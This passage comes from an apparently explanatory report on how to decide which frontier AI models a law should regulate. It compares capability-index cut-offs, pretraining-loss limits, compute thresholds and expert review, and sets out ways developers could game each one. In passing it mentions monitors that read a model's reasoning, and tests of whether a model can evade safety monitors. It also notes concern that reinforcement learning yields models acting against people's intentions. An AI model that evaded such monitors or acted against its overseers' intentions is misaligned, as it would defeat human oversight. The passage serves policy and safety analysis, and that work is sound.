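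With a cut-off of 150, the number of models that qualify would depend heavily on the decision rule. Only Gemini 3 Pro qualifies if the whole interval must be above the cut-off, six models qualify if the score must be at least 150, and nine qualify if the upper bound counts. One of the nine is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scores only 145.3 but has an interval 13 points wide. OpenAI's o3 scores higher, at 146.8, but would not qualify because its interval is narrower. Under the upper-bound rule, a developer could therefore avoid the duty by having its model tested more thoroughly, as in the invented example.

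Lewis mainly objects that the index ranks models but doesn't measure how far apart they are. The distances depend on the S-shaped curve, and other curves can fit the results equally well. He compares the index to IQ, where nobody knows whether the step from 85 to 100 is the same size as the step from 130 to 145. This matters less for a cut-off, because a regulator can check whether a model ranks above a reference model without knowing by how much.

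Distances do matter for a rule about the pace of progress, such as Anthropic's AI research threshold. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began growing about 90 percent faster in April 2024, and it cites a similar change in METR's time horizons as support. Lewis suggests that both changes could reflect the same measurement artefact, because people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time.

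Interested parties can influence scores by choosing which benchmarks and results to include. Anthropic's internal version of the index puts o3 at 149, the top of Epoch AI's interval. Because the program fits all the data at once, adding a benchmark can also change the scores of models that nobody has retested. A law would have to specify one version of the index or accept that an old model could cross the threshold without having changed.

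### A limit on pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage:

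loss = −(average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants to use prediction loss for shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and it published the losses of OpenAI's own models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent.

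Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He didn't say which capabilities or give a value for the first limit.

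Loss avoids most of the problems with agentic scores. Measuring it requires no scaffold, tools, time limit, elicitation or random sampling of tokens, so repeated measurements of the same model on the same text should hardly differ. A developer also knows the loss before starting the expensive work of turning the model into an agent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, such as for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

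His most important objection is that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows the evidence, which Kaplan took mostly from OpenAI's figures, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
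| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Noise in the index can't explain this difference, because Epoch AI's intervals for the two models are more than 4 points apart. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A weakly elicited agentic score also gives only a lower bound.

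The objection is based on models from 2024 and early 2025, when most progress came from the second stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pretraining has improved quickly since then. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the losses of OpenAI's models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the faster rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. Loss would therefore have been a poor guide in 2024 and is probably a better one now, though a large gain from reinforcement learning could make it misleading again.

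Kaplan also thinks developers could make the number worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A developer could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would then give every Z in the test text a probability of zero, making its loss infinite. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) or a different training objective was cheating.

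Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. That further training would be a form of elicitation, which again raises the question of how hard the auditors should try.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

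Comparing losses between developers is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, provided both developers used the same text. OpenAI measured its losses on a private sample of its own code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared dataset.

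Loss can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. Suppose one model gives the correct answer to each of ten yes-or-no questions a probability of 55 percent, and another gives it 99 percent on nine questions and 5 percent on the tenth. The first model gets all ten right but has a worse loss, 0.60, than the second, which gets one wrong and has a loss of 0.31.

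Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, although they prefer other ways of slowing AI development. They consider blatant cheating easy to detect and think the standard could improve over time. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so that progress would jump when the limit ended or someone stole the methods.

Kaplan would rather track loss alongside the model's ability after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent auditors working inside each company would check the numbers. This would cover what loss misses, but scores for ability after training would again depend on the choice of prompts, scaffolds and effort.

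### Counting training compute

Training compute is the easiest measure to apply because it doesn't depend on how a model is tested. Two people using the same records and counting rules should get nearly the same answer. Outsiders without those records estimate it much less accurately.

The weakness of using training compute as the basis for designation is that better methods let developers build stronger models with the same compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that people outside the company usually overestimate the figure.

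California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, 10^26 operations, to define a frontier model. If the statute counts operations as Anthropic does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside the definition, however capable they are. Anthropic could still have duties under the law because of other models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is more likely to include models like these, but it also covers a growing number of weaker ones.

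A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers loss a much better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a compute count misses. Neither is a good measure of what reinforcement learning adds. A compute count includes the operations used in that stage, but doesn't show how much the model gains from them.

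Compute is therefore better for deciding which models to test than for judging what they can do. A compute threshold used this way can be low, because a weak model that exceeds it would just be tested and fail. The threshold would need to be lowered regularly as methods improve.

### Leaving it to experts

Experts can weigh benchmark scores, transcripts, staff surveys and company records together. They can disregard a score that came from a broken scaffold, or take seriously a new technique that no protocol mentions. Anthropic relied on this kind of judgement when Claude Opus 4.5 narrowly passed one of its automated tests for AI research.

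Companies are starting to provide more evidence that a designation could rest on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal systems and data to monitor such figures.

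The disadvantage is that nobody can check where the line falls. In its assessment of Anthropic's research pace, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. A second panel could honestly reach the opposite conclusion from the same files, and a reader of the public version couldn't tell which panel was right.

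A company that controls access to the evidence can also influence the outcome. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and monitoring. METR saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. That is good access for a voluntary arrangement, but Anthropic still decided what to provide. A legal power to demand documents would reduce this problem, but developers still wouldn't know in advance where the line is, as they would with a cut-off.

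### Does noise rule out capability triggers?

Much of the evidence favours people who think a designation should not rest on capability scores. Changing the scaffold or hosting company can change a score by more than 20 points, and the developer that the law would regulate often chooses both. A low score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Tests also stop being useful quickly, and replacing them takes a lot of work. If a tester writes 50 new tasks that each take an expert 32 hours and has two experts do each one, the timing alone takes 3,200 hours.

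Lewis doesn't discuss legal triggers, but his argument also supports this side. If no scale measures how much capability a model has, a cut-off of 50 percent has no natural meaning, and a legislator may prefer to regulate something that can be counted.

People who favour stated protocols answer that a trigger doesn't need a perfect scale. Lewis himself notes that exam scores have the same flaws and that people still use them to decide who passes. A law can name the tasks, scaffolds, budgets and number of runs, and state how it treats the interval. Differences in setup then stop being errors, because the law defines the setup. Run-to-run variance remains, but ten runs reduce it to about half a point on a benchmark of 500 tasks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some companies' safety policies already work partly this way.

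This answer is more convincing for consistency than for safety. A protocol can produce the same score every time and still badly underestimate a model, as CORE-Agent did with GPT-5.4. The regulator would then know precisely how the model typically performs in an outdated setup, but the danger depends on the best performance that someone else can get from it. Keeping the protocol close to that level takes continual work by people who, unlike the developer, want to find high scores.

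Rejecting capability triggers has a drawback, because the steadier measures also misclassify models. If a tester runs an agentic test once and its scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a model whose true score is 1 point above the line will wrongly escape designation about a quarter of the time. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations will always miss a highly capable model trained with 5 × 10^25, even if the operations are recounted.
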